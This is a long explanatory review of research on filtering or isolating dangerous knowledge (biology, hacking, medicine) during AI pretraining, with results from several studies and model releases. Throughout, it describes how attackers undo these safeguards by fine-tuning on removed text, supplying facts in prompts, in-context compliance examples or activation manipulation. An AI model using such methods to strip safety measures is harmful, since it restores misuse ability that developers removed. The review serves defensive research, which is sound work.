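The team released its models so that others could test them. EleutherAI's *deep ignorance unfiltered*, the page for the baseline model, lists 18, most of them with intermediate versions saved during training. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) argues from a mathematical analysis and short tests on two of these models that missing information doesn't by itself guarantee slow relearning, and that the filtered model's advantage can disappear under some conditions. *Deep Ignorance* allows for this possibility, warning that its attacks show only the least that an attacker could achieve.

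Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) applied the same idea to protein language models in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*. These models learn from sequences of amino acids instead of words, and biologists use them to predict, for instance, how a mutation will affect a protein. The team, which included researchers from the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, trained models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins in the training data.

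Filtering worked better as the models grew. The filtered models gained only 36% as much from the increase in size as the unfiltered models at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, but 99% as much for non-viral proteins. This is encouraging for developers, because larger models might have been able to work out the missing material from what remained. However, most of the loss in performance was on one family of viruses, and the team trained only one model for each combination of size and filter.

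Fine-tuning on the removed proteins undid the protection. The filtered models then matched the unfiltered ones in predicting viral sequences, and matched or nearly matched them on mutations. Even for the largest model, the fine-tuning cost less than $80 in computing time. The cost rose with model size, so it might become an obstacle for much larger models.

This result looks much worse for filtering than the one in *Deep Ignorance*, but the two tests differ. Maiwald and colleagues fine-tuned on up to about 0.4% as many tokens as were used in the original training, roughly seven times the share in *Deep Ignorance*. They also trained on the same kind of sequences that they later tested, while the language models in *Deep Ignorance* had to learn facts from papers and then use them to answer questions. Most viral protein sequences are also public, so having to find suitable data offers little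 protection there.

Maiwald and colleagues also estimate that undoing the filter in *Deep Ignorance* would cost less than $100 for someone who already had suitable text. They assume that 10,000 steps are enough for a full recovery, but the filtered models were still behind the unfiltered one at that point, so the true cost is probably higher. Even ten times that amount for computing would stop very few organizations.

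It is uncertain how far these results extend to current models. The 6.9-billion-parameter models were trained on 550 billion tokens, while recent corpora contain tens of trillions. The unfiltered model scored 53% on the original biology test, compared with 72% for Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model of similar size from 2024. None of the models in either experiment was trained as a chatbot or could reason at length before answering, so the experiments did not test whether a stronger model could work out the missing facts.

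### Knowledge supplied in the prompt

Filtering limits what a model learns in training, but the model can still use the filtered information if it is given in the prompt. Deep Ignorance tested this with 1,000 multiple-choice questions that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote from summaries of threat papers. Each question was meant to be hard for a non-expert but easy for anyone who had the summary. The filtered models did little better than chance without the summaries, but almost as well as the unfiltered model when given them.

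This matters more as models gain access to search engines. If a model can find a paper online, removing that paper from its training data may achieve little. Deep Ignorance points out that a person could use the same search engine directly, so in such cases the model may not add much. That is true of a single fact that is easy to look up. It is less reassuring when the information is scattered over many technical papers, since people use language models to find and explain such material.

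Circuit breaking did better here. Models protected by it often failed to answer even when the summary contained the answer, because the method disrupts how they process the subject, whether the facts come from the weights or the prompt. The two defences complement each other, and models with both were harder to break than models with only one, either by putting example questions in the prompt or by manipulating their activations directly.

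But none of the defences the team tested withstood an attacker who combined retraining with supplied text. Filtering and circuit breaking together therefore make an open-weight model harder to misuse, but they don't make misuse impossible.

A company that keeps its model on its own servers could use the same weakness to its benefit. It could train the model without the sensitive material and connect it to a database of that material only for approved users, such as virologists at a known laboratory. Those users would get most of the benefit, and nobody else could extract the knowledge from the model with a prompt.

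### Training on false biology

Teaching a model false facts might slow an attacker down more than just leaving out true ones. Anthropic had already reported some success in giving models false beliefs by fine-tuning them on invented documents. The *Deep Ignorance* team had Claude rewrite the threat papers in two ways and mixed the results into the final phase of training. One version changed names, numbers and technical terms but was meant to look right to a non-expert. The example that the team gave Claude to follow misspelled the name of the anthrax bacterium and described its colonies as small, orange and square. The other version kept the topic of each paragraph but filled it with jumbled high-school cell biology.

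Training filtered models on false papers about biological threats didn't help. The models relearned the subject slightly more slowly, as measured by tests that showed the answer options, but otherwise they were no more resistant to relearning it than models with filtering alone. On several measures, the false papers raised scores on the threat test.

Because the false papers couldn't have taught the models true biology, the team suspects that they made the models more familiar with the vocabulary and better at picking out plausible-looking answers, and that the falsehoods were too disorganized to be convincing. Claude rewrote each paper separately, so an invented fact in one could contradict an invented fact in another, and no single false answer had much support. A consistent set of falsehoods might work better, but creating one for a whole field would take much more work. Training on it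 would also leave legitimate users with a model that gives confident wrong answers about disease, whereas a model that only lacked the knowledge might at least respond that it doesn't know.

### Removing knowledge and removing behaviour

The success of filtering here seems to conflict with the results on toxic text. Li and colleagues found that models trained with some 4chan posts were easier to make polite, and Maini and colleagues (2025) found that filtering out harmful text could leave a model more vulnerable to certain attacks. To investigate, *Deep Ignorance* tested two 1.7-billion-parameter chat models from Maini and colleagues, one trained on filtered data and one on unfiltered, by trying to make them comply with harmful requests.

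The filtered model was only slightly harder to corrupt by fine-tuning, but much easier to corrupt by putting examples of compliance in the prompt. Circuit breaking protected both models fairly well.

Deep Ignorance argues that models acquire knowledge and behaviour from training data in different ways. A precise scientific fact appears in few documents, so removing them should keep a model from learning it. Rudeness and willingness to comply with harmful requests don't depend on any particular fact, so filtering should work poorly against them.

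This also fits the image experiments, where models trained without unsafe pictures still produced some. But the team presents it as speculation, and its evidence has gaps. The biology models and the chat models differed in size, training data and filters. The tests differed too, since the biology tests measured whether a model could answer correctly and the chat tests mostly measured whether it was willing to help.

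The categories also overlap. Writing software to break into a computer takes some specialized facts but also general programming skill, which a model can learn from millions of harmless documents. The team's hypothesis makes no clear prediction for such cases, and *Deep Ignorance* tested only biology.

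## What AI companies filter and what they disclose

In the same month as *Deep Ignorance*, the AI company Anthropic published *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025). The researchers removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from a corpus and trained models from scratch on the rest. They compared several filters by their effect on the finished model, and the results didn't match the filters' scores on labelled documents. They left the question of relearning to future work.

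### Choosing a filter

The most expensive filter was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a large general-purpose model, prompted with a "constitution" (a written description of what counts as harmful). A second filter was a much smaller model, fine-tuned on labelled examples. The team also tried a fastText classifier and a plain search for the names of dangerous things. Another method compared an ordinary language model with one trained on harmful documents. It flagged a page if the second model predicted the text much better than the first, because the page then probably resembled those documents.

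The team had no labelled documents to test these filters on, so it generated some. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered harmless chemistry and biology questions from MMLU, and a version of the model without the usual refusal training answered questions from WMDP. Among the filters, the prompted Sonnet was best at distinguishing the two sets of answers, with an F1 score of 0.96, followed by the small fine-tuned model with 0.94.

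Running Sonnet on a whole corpus took too much compute, so the team scanned the corpus with the small model and tried adding Sonnet as a second step. The second step removed the filter's benefit. Models trained on the resulting data scored slightly higher on WMDP than models trained on unfiltered data, whereas filtering with the small model alone lowered the score. Presumably Sonnet cleared many pages that the small model had correctly flagged.

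Chen and colleagues tentatively suggest two explanations. Real documents may differ too much from the generated ones, or harm may be too subtle to define in a prompt and easier to learn from examples. The first is quite plausible, because every test document was a model's answer to an exam question, and Sonnet was grading text that it, or a close variant, had written. A real corpus contains patents, theses and forum arguments, in which the dangerous part may be one paragraph in thirty pages. A lead of 0.02 on the generated answers is therefore very weak evidence about performance on real documents.

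The same problem could affect other filters known only from their scores on labelled pages, such as HarmFormer.

### A third of a small lead

Anthropic's headline result is a 33% reduction in harmful knowledge. The unfiltered model answered 33.7% of the WMDP questions correctly and the filtered one 30.8%. Random guessing scores 25%, so the team measured how much of the lead over guessing had disappeared:

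$$\frac{33.7 - 30.8}{33.7 - 25} = \frac{2.9}{8.7} \approx 33\%$$

In absolute terms, the filtered model got about three fewer questions right per hundred. Each score has a margin of 0.4 points, which gives the 33% figure a margin of five or six points either way.

Subtracting the guessing score is reasonable, but the result doesn't show how little the unfiltered model knew. If a model either knows an answer or picks at random, the unfiltered model's 33.7% means it knew about 12% of the answers, and the filtered model's 30.8% means it knew about 8%. Because this filter had little knowledge to remove, *Deep Ignorance* is stronger evidence, as filtering there removed about half of an 18-point lead.

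The 33% could be too low or too high. If some of the unfiltered model's lead came from cues in WMDP's answer options, which a filter wouldn't affect, then the filter removed more than 33% of the actual knowledge. But the team tried several thresholds for removing a document and reported the figure for one that worked well, and choosing a threshold after seeing the results tends to overstate the filter's effect.

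At the chosen threshold, the team found no significant drop in performance on mathematics, code, prose or general MMLU questions. They also found none on MMLU's chemistry and biology questions, where an overly aggressive filter would lower scores first. As in *Deep Ignorance*, both models in each pair trained on the same amount of data.

Anthropic described the models only as medium-sized and didn't publish the share of the corpus that it removed. Without that share, outsiders can't estimate how much legitimate science the filter discarded. The team read samples of the flagged text and found that they matched what it wanted to remove, which checks the filter's precision but not its recall. Anthropic has since worked on confining dangerous knowledge to modules that a developer can remove after training.

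### Kimi K3.1 Pro and hacking

Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, ran the first large test of filtering out hacking-related data. It announced the open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro on 24 October 2026. The Indian Express reported that Moonshot had removed cyber-related data from the training corpus and from the model's reinforcement-learning environments, which are sets of tasks that a model practises on late in training, with successful attempts reinforced. On Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, the model scored 81.0%, compared with 90.5% for a similar version trained without these measures.

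According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Maier's (2026) blog post about the launch, the test uses recently disclosed vulnerabilities in real software, such as the Linux kernel. The model gets the source code, the compiled program and a short hint. To pass, it must make the program run arbitrary code within three attempts.

Filtering removed about a tenth of the measured ability. This figure needs no correction for guessing, because nobody produces a working exploit by guessing. Moonshot acknowledged that the filtered model still outperformed its predecessor, Kimi K3, so the filter slowed the growth in hacking skill but did not reverse it.

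Even the drop of a tenth is uncertain, because the test may be very small. IT之家's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, a Chinese news report, includes a results table, apparently Moonshot's, in which two other models score 85.7% and 57.1% on the same test. These scores and Moonshot's 81.0% and 90.5% match 18, 12, 17 and 19 out of 21. The number of tasks could also be a multiple of 21, but if it is 21, the filter's entire effect was two tasks, which could easily be chance.

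The effect might really be small, for at least two reasons. First, the filter came late. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a further-trained version of Kimi K3. According to Maier, Moonshot traced the hacking skill to security tasks in reinforcement learning and to security content in mid-training, a stage after pretraining that uses a smaller, more selective corpus, and it removed material from those two stages. Whatever Kimi K3 learned about hacking in pretraining is probably still in the weights. Second, Moonshot deliberately kept the general coding tasks, and a model that programs well may be able to work out an exploit from the source code without having been trained on many exploits. Moonshot's comparison can't separate these explanations, and only the first suggests that filtering earlier would work better.

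Moonshot's stated aim is to avoid releasing open weights with greater hacking ability than existing closed models, and it doesn't claim to have made the model harmless. The results in the table are consistent with that aim. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 74.7% on ExploitBench and 20.7% on ExploitGym, two other tests of exploiting software. Three closed models from Anthropic and OpenAI scored 83% to 100% on the first and 30% to 42% on the second.

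This is a weak standard, though. It lets open-weight models get better at hacking every time closed models improve, but the developer of a closed model can monitor its users and cut them off. Moonshot responds that open models help more organizations inspect their own software, including old systems that get little attention. That is a real benefit, but the filter presumably reduces it, since defenders also need a model that can find vulnerabilities.

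Moonshot had promised the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro by 4 November. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported their release the next day. The model soon ranked first among open-weight models on Agent Arena, an outside ranking that is based on more than 17,500 sessions with real users and measures everyday work rather than hacking. NIST, the US standards agency, has reported that government testers in the UK and the US had already run ExploitBench on Kimi K3. They could therefore test K3.1 Pro the same way.

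Such a test could measure how well the released model hacks, but not how much the filter changed that ability. Outsiders would also need to test a version trained with the removed text left in, which the *Deep Ignorance* team released for its own models.

There is also no published test of how quickly fine-tuning would restore the lost skill. The model's size makes fine-tuning harder. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, and IT之家 puts the full-precision weights at about 5.6 terabytes. That is far more than a home computer can handle, but a company or a well-funded criminal group could rent the necessary hardware.

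### What other developers disclose

OpenAI also filtered the data for gpt-oss, the open-weight models it released in August 2025. In the model card, the document that accompanies a release, it reported reusing filters from GPT-4o that target text on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI didn't say how much text the filters removed, and it didn't compare the models with versions trained on unfiltered data.

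OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss to see how dangerous an attacker could make it in biology and hacking, and concluded that the fine-tuned models stayed below its threshold for high risk. This test is arguably more useful than a score for the filter when deciding whether to release a model. But it doesn't show whether the filter helped, because the models might have stayed below the threshold without it.

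Google's model card for Gemma 3, an open-weight model from March 2025, is vaguer. It lists filtering to remove child sexual abuse material and some personal and other sensitive data, and filtering for quality and safety in line with Google's policies. A reader can't tell whether these filters would have removed a virology protocol.

In the abstract of the *Beam Model Technical Report*, Reflection reports that its open-weight model refuses or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests and complies with 81.5% of harmless ones. Two outside companies, Gray Swan and Irregular, also tested the model before release. Refusal rates are useful, but they measure how a model responds to requests, not what it knows, and anyone with the weights can try to train the model to stop refusing.

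Companies have a fair argument for keeping some details private, since an attacker could use a list of a filter's search terms, or of the papers it removed, as a reading list. This argument doesn't apply to the percentage of documents removed, the error rates on real pages, or the scores of a model trained with and without the filter. *Deep Ignorance* reports figures of this kind for biology. Anthropic and Moonshot published before-and-after scores, but Maier notes that Moonshot's launch post gives no information about the training data as a whole.

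### Official rules

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary guide to complying with the EU's AI Act, lists filtering and cleaning training data among its examples of safety mitigations for the most capable models. Because it is only an example, a developer can follow the code without doing it. Under the code, mitigations should also hold up against attacks such as fine-tuning. This makes filtering more important for open-weight models, because screening their inputs and outputs, another of the examples, isn't possible.

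The AI Act separately requires developers to publish a summary of their training data. In the official template, they must describe in general terms how they removed illegal content. These descriptions probably won't reveal much about filters for dangerous knowledge, since most of the text those filters target is legal, like the papers that *Deep Ignorance* filtered out.

The Indian Express reports that about a week before Moonshot's announcement, China's government published draft export controls that would ban exporting AI technology for generating malware and restrict tools that use AI to discover vulnerabilities. If publishing a model's weights counts as an export, Chinese developers would have a legal reason to weaken these skills in a model before releasing it. A drop from 90.5% to 81.0% might not satisfy such a rule, because the released model can still find and exploit vulnerabilities.

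## Filtering tokens and isolating knowledge in removable modules

The harm filters described so far keep or drop whole documents, which are often the wrong unit. A thesis on water treatment may be harmless except for one paragraph on growing a pathogen, and a document filter must either keep that paragraph or drop the whole thesis. Most of the documents that the word list flagged in *Deep Ignorance* were harmless, so dropping them all would lose usable text. Models can also learn from fragments in the pages that a filter keeps. GPT-2, which OpenAI trained on English web pages, picked up some basic French from the occasional French phrases in them.

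In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford filtered individual tokens instead. Their models had 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and were too small to show any real skill at dangerous work, so the researchers used medicine as a stand-in. They tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping knowledge of biology, the most closely related field.

### Labelling tokens cheaply

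Token filtering needs a label for every token, and labeling them by hand would take far too long. Rathi and Radford got their labels from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activations into thousands of features, many of which respond to a recognizable subject. They used a public one made for Gemma 2 9B, an open-weight Google model. One language model described each feature, and another judged whether the description was medical. After dropping poorly described features, the researchers had 600 medical ones.

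A token counted as medical if it strongly activated at least two of these features. The label then spread to neighbouring tokens that activated at least one of them, even weakly, so that it covered whole phrases as well as keywords.

To save compute, the researchers labelled only a sample this way and trained a small classifier on 8.2 million of the tokens. The classifier combines two language models, one processing the text forwards and the other backwards, because the words on both sides determine whether "virus" refers to medicine or computer security. A version with 122 million parameters had an F1 score of 0.88 on web pages, compared with 0.81 for a version of ModernBERT three times its size. The final, larger classifier reached 0.89. These scores measure agreement with the autoencoder's labels, which contain mistakes.

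### Masking a token or hiding it

In this invented sentence from a travel diary, the classifier might mark the words in bold:

> The ferry docked at noon, the ship's doctor **gave Karim 300 milligrams of aspirin to thin his blood**, and we went to look for a hotel.

Rathi and Radford tried two ways of filtering such words. With loss masking, the model reads the whole sentence, but the training program ignores its errors in predicting the bold words. The model still uses those words as context to predict the rest of the sentence, so it may learn something about them indirectly. With removal, the program also replaces each bold token with the same placeholder. The model never sees the medical words, but it has to learn from an incomplete sentence.

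The researchers compared token filtering with document filtering by training 521-million-parameter models on corpora with 3% to 50% of the tokens filtered out. When both methods increased prediction error on medical papers by the same amount, token filtering harmed predictions on biology papers less than document filtering did.

Both kinds of filtering worked better on larger models. For the largest models, the researchers estimated that an unfiltered model would need about 1/30 of the compute to predict medical text as well as one trained with document filtering, and less than 1/7,000 of the compute to match one trained with token removal.

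The 7,000 figure is less certain than it looks because it seems to come from extending a trend line. The study's models differ in compute by a factor of about 100, so an unfiltered model with 1/7,000 of the largest model's compute would be smaller than any of them. The figure also measures how well the model predicts medical words, which the filter kept it from being trained to do.

Tests with questions are more informative. After training to answer multiple-choice questions, the largest token-filtered models did about as well as random guessing on two sets of medical exam questions. They did slightly worse than the unfiltered model on biology and about the same on other subjects. Claude Sonnet 4 graded free-form answers to common health questions. It marked the token-filtered models correct at most about a tenth as often as the unfiltered one, and one filtered model described bone cysts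 as a type of bacteria.

Fine-tuning on medical papers could still restore the lost ability. For the largest models, this took 13 times as many tokens after token removal as after RMU, a leading unlearning method that scrambles a model's internal representation of a subject. After loss masking, it took three times as many as after RMU, so hiding the words from the model altogether made a large difference.

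### Wrong labels and refusals

Rathi and Radford flipped a random share of the labels and found that even a small increase in errors made filtering much less effective. They compensated by lowering the threshold for marking a token as medical. This removes more harmless text and makes the model worse at everything, but a larger model can relearn more of the harmless material from what remains. A developer with enough compute can therefore get good results from a poor classifier.

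The researchers also tried coarser labels, giving every token in a sentence or document the same label. Classifiers trained on these labels were only slightly worse as filters. Coarser labels could help with filtering weapons knowledge, for which a public autoencoder may have too few relevant features.

A model with no knowledge of a subject might also fail to recognize when to refuse questions about it. Longpre and colleagues had similarly found that models trained on data filtered for toxicity were worse at detecting it. Rathi and Radford trained their largest chat models to refuse health questions and answer general ones, then tested them on new questions of both kinds. The model trained with token removal refused health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing notably more general questions. The document-filtered model refused general questions almost as often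 as health questions.

The likely reason is that the token-filtered model only has to distinguish familiar words from unfamiliar ones. Recognizing toxicity is harder because an insult can consist entirely of familiar words. In line with this explanation, the filtered models had trouble telling neurology from infectious disease, since both subjects had been filtered out of their training data. A developer would probably have difficulty making such a model refuse questions about one filtered subject but discuss another. The refusal test was also fairly easy because the researchers had removed medical questions from the general set. Harmless biology questions would have made it harder.

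### Confining knowledge to part of a model

Token filtering still requires finding the unwanted text, and the model learns from any passage that the classifier misses. An alternative is to train on the unwanted text but control where the model stores what it learns, then delete that part of the model.

In an ordinary training step, the model predicts some text and the training program measures the error. The program then calculates a gradient, which indicates how to change each parameter to reduce the error, and uses it to adjust all the parameters. Gradient routing (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) blocks or weakens some of these adjustments depending on the text.

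One experiment tested whether gradient routing could remove what a small model had learned from children's stories that mentioned trees or forests. The researchers added extra neurons to the model, directed most of the learning from those stories into them, and deleted them after training. When every such story was labeled, filtering the stories out was more robust to retraining than gradient routing. When some labels were missing, gradient routing removed more than filtering did, but the model also got worse at other stories.

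The method can also remove knowledge learned from unlabelled text, which Cloud and colleagues attribute to "absorption". Labelled examples build up useful features in the extra neurons, and the model then uses those features on unlabelled text about the same subject. This leaves less error for the rest of the model to correct, so the rest learns less about the subject. In another experiment, they routed only the token for "California" to one slot in a model's activations, but the slot also became associated with "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento".

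Their test on a larger model was less convincing. They routed 20 virology-related tokens in a 700-million-parameter model, and deleting the chosen neurons damaged its predictions of ordinary web text even more than its predictions of the WMDP threat papers. They repaired some of the damage with brief fine-tuning, then retrained the model on two threat papers. Its prediction error was then 0.18 higher than before deletion on threat papers and 0.03 higher on web text. The larger increase on threat papers suggests that the removal was targeted, but retraining on only two papers is a very weak attack.

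Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, improved the method by reserving a small set of neurons and attention heads in every layer for the unwanted subject. They call their version Selective Gradient Masking. It controls which parameters each kind of text can change:

| Training text | Changes the reserved parameters? | Changes the other parameters? |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as unwanted | Yes | No |
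| Labelled as wanted | No, because they are switched off | Yes |
| Unlabelled | Yes | Yes |

During training, the developer switches off the reserved parameters on some of the wanted text, so that the rest of the model learns to work without them. After training, the developer sets the reserved parameters to zero.

The team measured how much unlabelled text leaks into the other parameters by training a small model on stories in English and Spanish and trying to remove the Spanish. It left 20% of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After deletion, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model that had seen just under one million tokens of it. In effect, less than 1% of the unlabelled text had leaked, whereas an ordinary filter that missed the same text would have let the model learn from all of it. Leakage fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million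 parameters.

The team had chosen the unlabelled stories at random, which real classifiers don't do. Its second, more realistic experiment removed biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on English Wikipedia, using labels from Wikipedia's own topic classifier. Those labels contain ordinary mistakes, and many articles on other subjects include some biology. The team compared its method with a weak filter that dropped only biology articles and a strict one that also dropped medicine, chemistry and environment.

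Selective Gradient Masking removed more biology knowledge than either filter and preserved more knowledge of neighbouring subjects than the strict filter. It needed about 5 or 6% more compute to reach the same general performance.

It also held up well under retraining. Restoring its biology knowledge to the level of an unfiltered model took 92 million tokens of biology text, the same as for the strict filter, compared with 13 million after RMU. The original corpus contained only about 137 million tokens of biology, so 92 million is a lot of retraining. Some of the resistance probably came from the model being slightly worse overall. When the team compared it with filtered models of equal general ability, it was about as resistant as the weak filter.

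### One training step in GRAM

Selective Gradient Masking gives a developer two versions of a model, one with knowledge of the sensitive subject and one without. A developer might want more versions because customers need different knowledge. A vaccine laboratory needs to know about virology, for example, and a security company about hacking. Training a separate filtered model for each would be very expensive. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) tried to solve this problem in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*. AE Studio, a software company, did the work in collaboration with Anthropic.

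Their method, Gradient-Routed Auxiliary Modules (GRAM), adds small modules to the model's feed-forward layers, one for each sensitive subject. The output of a layer is a sum,

$$h_{\text{out}} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} m_i\,E_i(h_{\text{in}})$$

where $h_{\text{in}}$ is the layer's input, $E_1$ is the core that every user gets, and the other $E_i$ are the modules. Each $m_i$ is 1 if that part is on and 0 if it is off. The core is always on.

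The team's main experiment used 800-million-parameter models and 16 billion tokens of web pages, code and scientific papers. It added about 40 million tokens on each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a programming language that stood in for specialized code. A training step on a batch of virology papers works as follows:

1. The model predicts the text with the core and the virology module on and the other three modules off.
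2. The training program measures the error and calculates the gradients.
3. It updates the virology module.
4. With a probability of one half, it also updates the core and the other parameters that all subjects share, such as those for attention. Otherwise it leaves them unchanged.
5. It doesn't change the cybersecurity, nuclear or Lisp modules.

When the batch is general text, the program always updates the shared parameters. In about a fifth of these steps, it also turns on and updates one randomly chosen module, so that the model learns to handle general text with or without a module on.

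The fourth step is looser than Selective Gradient Masking, which never lets labelled virology text change the shared parameters. GRAM allows some virology knowledge into those parameters in exchange for better performance. In tests on small models, never updating the shared parameters on sensitive text removed the sensitive knowledge most cleanly but made predictions worse on everything else. Always updating them improved those predictions but left much more of that knowledge behind after deletion.

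After training, a developer can turn on the virology module for a vetted laboratory and leave it off for everyone else. For an open-weight release, the developer would have to delete the modules first, since anyone with the complete weights could turn them on.

### GRAM and separately filtered models

Roland and colleagues score each model against an ordinary one trained on all the data. A score of 1 means the model predicts a subject as well as the ordinary model, and 0.5 means it predicts the subject as well as the ordinary model did halfway through training.

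They first used children's stories on 48 topics and made four of the topics removable. They trained five filtered models. Four of these each kept one removable topic, and the fifth kept none. They tested whether a single GRAM model could match each of the five when different modules were turned on. The table also shows MaxEnt, an unlearning method. The scores are averages over the five versions.

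| Method | General stories | Kept topics | Removed topics | Removed topics after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| MaxEnt | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

GRAM nearly matched filtering on every measure. The scores on removed topics look high because children's stories have much in common, so a model that has never read about aliens can still predict most of the words in a story about them.

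GRAM also roughly matched filtering on the four real subjects, with a fifth of the training compute. So did a simpler method, in which the team trained one model without any of the sensitive text, froze it, and then trained a small add-on called a LoRA adapter for each subject. GRAM outperformed the adapters when users needed several subjects at once. Turning on all four modules left performance on virology unchanged, whereas turning on all four adapters made predictions worse in every category. Because the four modules work together, a developer can choose among 16 combinations from one training run.

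In the retraining test on real subjects, GRAM, filtering and the adapters all held up well, while retraining reversed most of MaxEnt's effect. But the attack was mild, since the team fine-tuned each model on only about half a million tokens per removed subject, or 1.3% of what the corpus contained on it. Shilov and colleagues needed about two-thirds of the amount of biology text in their original corpus to undo their own method. Roland and colleagues expect that an attacker with much more data could recover part of the knowledge even from a filtered model, so their test doesn't show how well GRAM would resist a determined attacker.

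The team then trained models of seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. For both GRAM and filtering, the performance gap between the removed subjects and the rest widened as the models grew. But the larger models were still better than smaller ones at the removed subjects in absolute terms, as Roland and colleagues note in their post on Anthropic's Alignment Science blog. Absolute performance matters more for misuse because it determines how much help a user can get.

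### Missing labels

The best argument for GRAM over filtering is that it tolerates missing labels. The team removed the labels from half of the training data for a 400-million-parameter model. The filter and the adapters had to treat the unlabelled text as general text, while GRAM turned on all its modules for that text and updated everything. After deletion, GRAM scored 0.60 on the removed subjects, compared with 0.85 for both alternatives. On general text, it scored slightly lower than filtering, at 0.96 against 0.99.

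This large difference fits the earlier evidence for absorption. But the missing labels were again random, so the labelled and unlabelled halves closely resembled each other. A classifier for weapons knowledge is more likely to miss unusual documents, such as a protocol described in slang or buried in a long patent. If those documents look less like the labelled ones, the module may absorb less of their content. The Wikipedia experiment suggests that the method can tolerate some realistic labelling errors, but the experiment used a small model and an easily recognized subject. Roland and colleagues list non-random label errors as an open question.

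According to the team's July 2026 post, Anthropic had not applied GRAM to any production model, so it was not part of Claude. The team had also not tested whether the modules stay separate during the later training that turns a pretrained model into a chat assistant. If the virology module is on during that training, some of its knowledge could spread into the shared parameters, where deleting the module would not remove it.

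## Rewriting and adding text instead of deleting it

When a classifier flags harmful text, a developer can delete it, rewrite it, attach a warning to it, or add other text to counteract it. Researchers have compared deletion with the other options for ordinary harmful web pages and for writing about AI systems that deceive people or turn against them.

### Grading pages from 0 to 5

Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on a corpus of about 600 billion tokens, mostly educational web pages, mathematics and code. They first scored the text for harm, from 0 (safe) to 5, with two models. One was a small classifier trained on 10,000 examples that GPT-4 had labelled, and the other was Qwen 2.5-7B, a general-purpose model prompted with the same instructions. They took the higher of the two scores because they worried more about missing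 harmful pages than about false alarms.

The scorers often flagged safe pages as harmful. Llama 3.1 8B, which the team also tried as a scorer, gave a 4 to a cheerful article about robotic sunglasses, citing self-harm and "potential radiation exposure". The combined scorer flagged more safe pages than the small classifier did alone. These errors matter less than they would in a deletion filter, because when the team rewrites a safe page by mistake, the rewritten version stays in the corpus.

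If Qwen read all 600 billion tokens, scoring them this way took about 1.4 times as much compute as pretraining the small model. For a model a hundred times larger, the same scoring would take a small fraction of the pretraining compute.

### Lessons, refusals and a warning tag

The team had Llama 3.1 8B rewrite the pages that scored 1 to 3, using 12 prompts that asked for formats such as podcasts and classroom lectures. This produced about 100 billion tokens. The rewrites were meant to keep the facts, unlike the false biology papers in *Deep Ignorance*, and to explain why the subject was sensitive, so that every sentence would be safe to read on its own.

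One original is a web page with a postcard of the lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota, in 1920. The caption describes the picture and notes that such postcards were popular souvenirs. The rewrite is a conversation in which a child asks a parent about the picture, and the parent explains that lynchings were a painful part of history connected to racism. The rewrite is gentler and arguably safer, but the excerpt printed in the paper leaves out the city, the year and the souvenir trade.

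The team turned each page that scored 4 or 5 into a dialogue instead of trying to keep its content. In these dialogues, a user asks for something harmful and an assistant politely refuses, gives a reason, and sometimes offers an alternative. The team replaced the labels "user" and "assistant" with various names and occupations so that the model wouldn't tie refusal to one format. Llama then rewrote the dialogues as articles on why such requests are wrong, which the team calls moral education.

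The last method keeps harmful text and marks it. The team inserted a special token meaning "potentially unsafe content" at random places in harmful passages, amounting to 5% of their length, and never in safe text. The model therefore learns to predict the tag when the surrounding text is harmful. A procedure called Safe Beam Search uses these predictions when the model writes:

1. The program keeps several partial answers and extends each with its most likely next tokens.
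2. For each extended answer, it checks how likely the model thinks the tag is to come next.
3. It discards the half of the answers with the highest tag probability.
4. From the rest, it keeps the answers that the model considers most likely overall, and repeats.

For example, a model that has written "People from that town are" might have "friendly" and "vermin" as candidates for the next word. If the tag has a 1% chance of following "friendly" and a 30% chance of following "vermin", the search drops "vermin", even if it is the more likely next word. The search always discards half of the candidates, however harmful they are, so it favors safer text but can't guarantee that the text is safe.

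The tag derives from conditional training, which Korbak and colleagues tested in 2023. The model learns to predict text along with a label for how people would rate it, so a developer can later ask for text that people would rate well. Maini and colleagues report that models of around 100 million parameters produced less toxic text with conditional training than with fine-tuning. Developers can also label other properties, such as a page's source, which hints at whether the page is true.

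### What each part contributed

After pretraining, the team gave every model the same chat training, which included examples of refusing harmful requests. It then fine-tuned the models on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, because even fine-tuning on harmless data can make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests. The table shows attack success rates after this last step. Most attacks are just harmful requests from one of four public test sets, and an attack succeeds if the model complies.

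| Pretraining data | Attack success |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 38.8% |
| Only pages that scored 0 | 43.8% |
| The same, plus rewritten pages | 33.6% |
| The same, plus refusals | 25.1% |
| The same, plus moral education | 20.0% |
| The same, plus the tag and Safe Beam Search | 8.4% |

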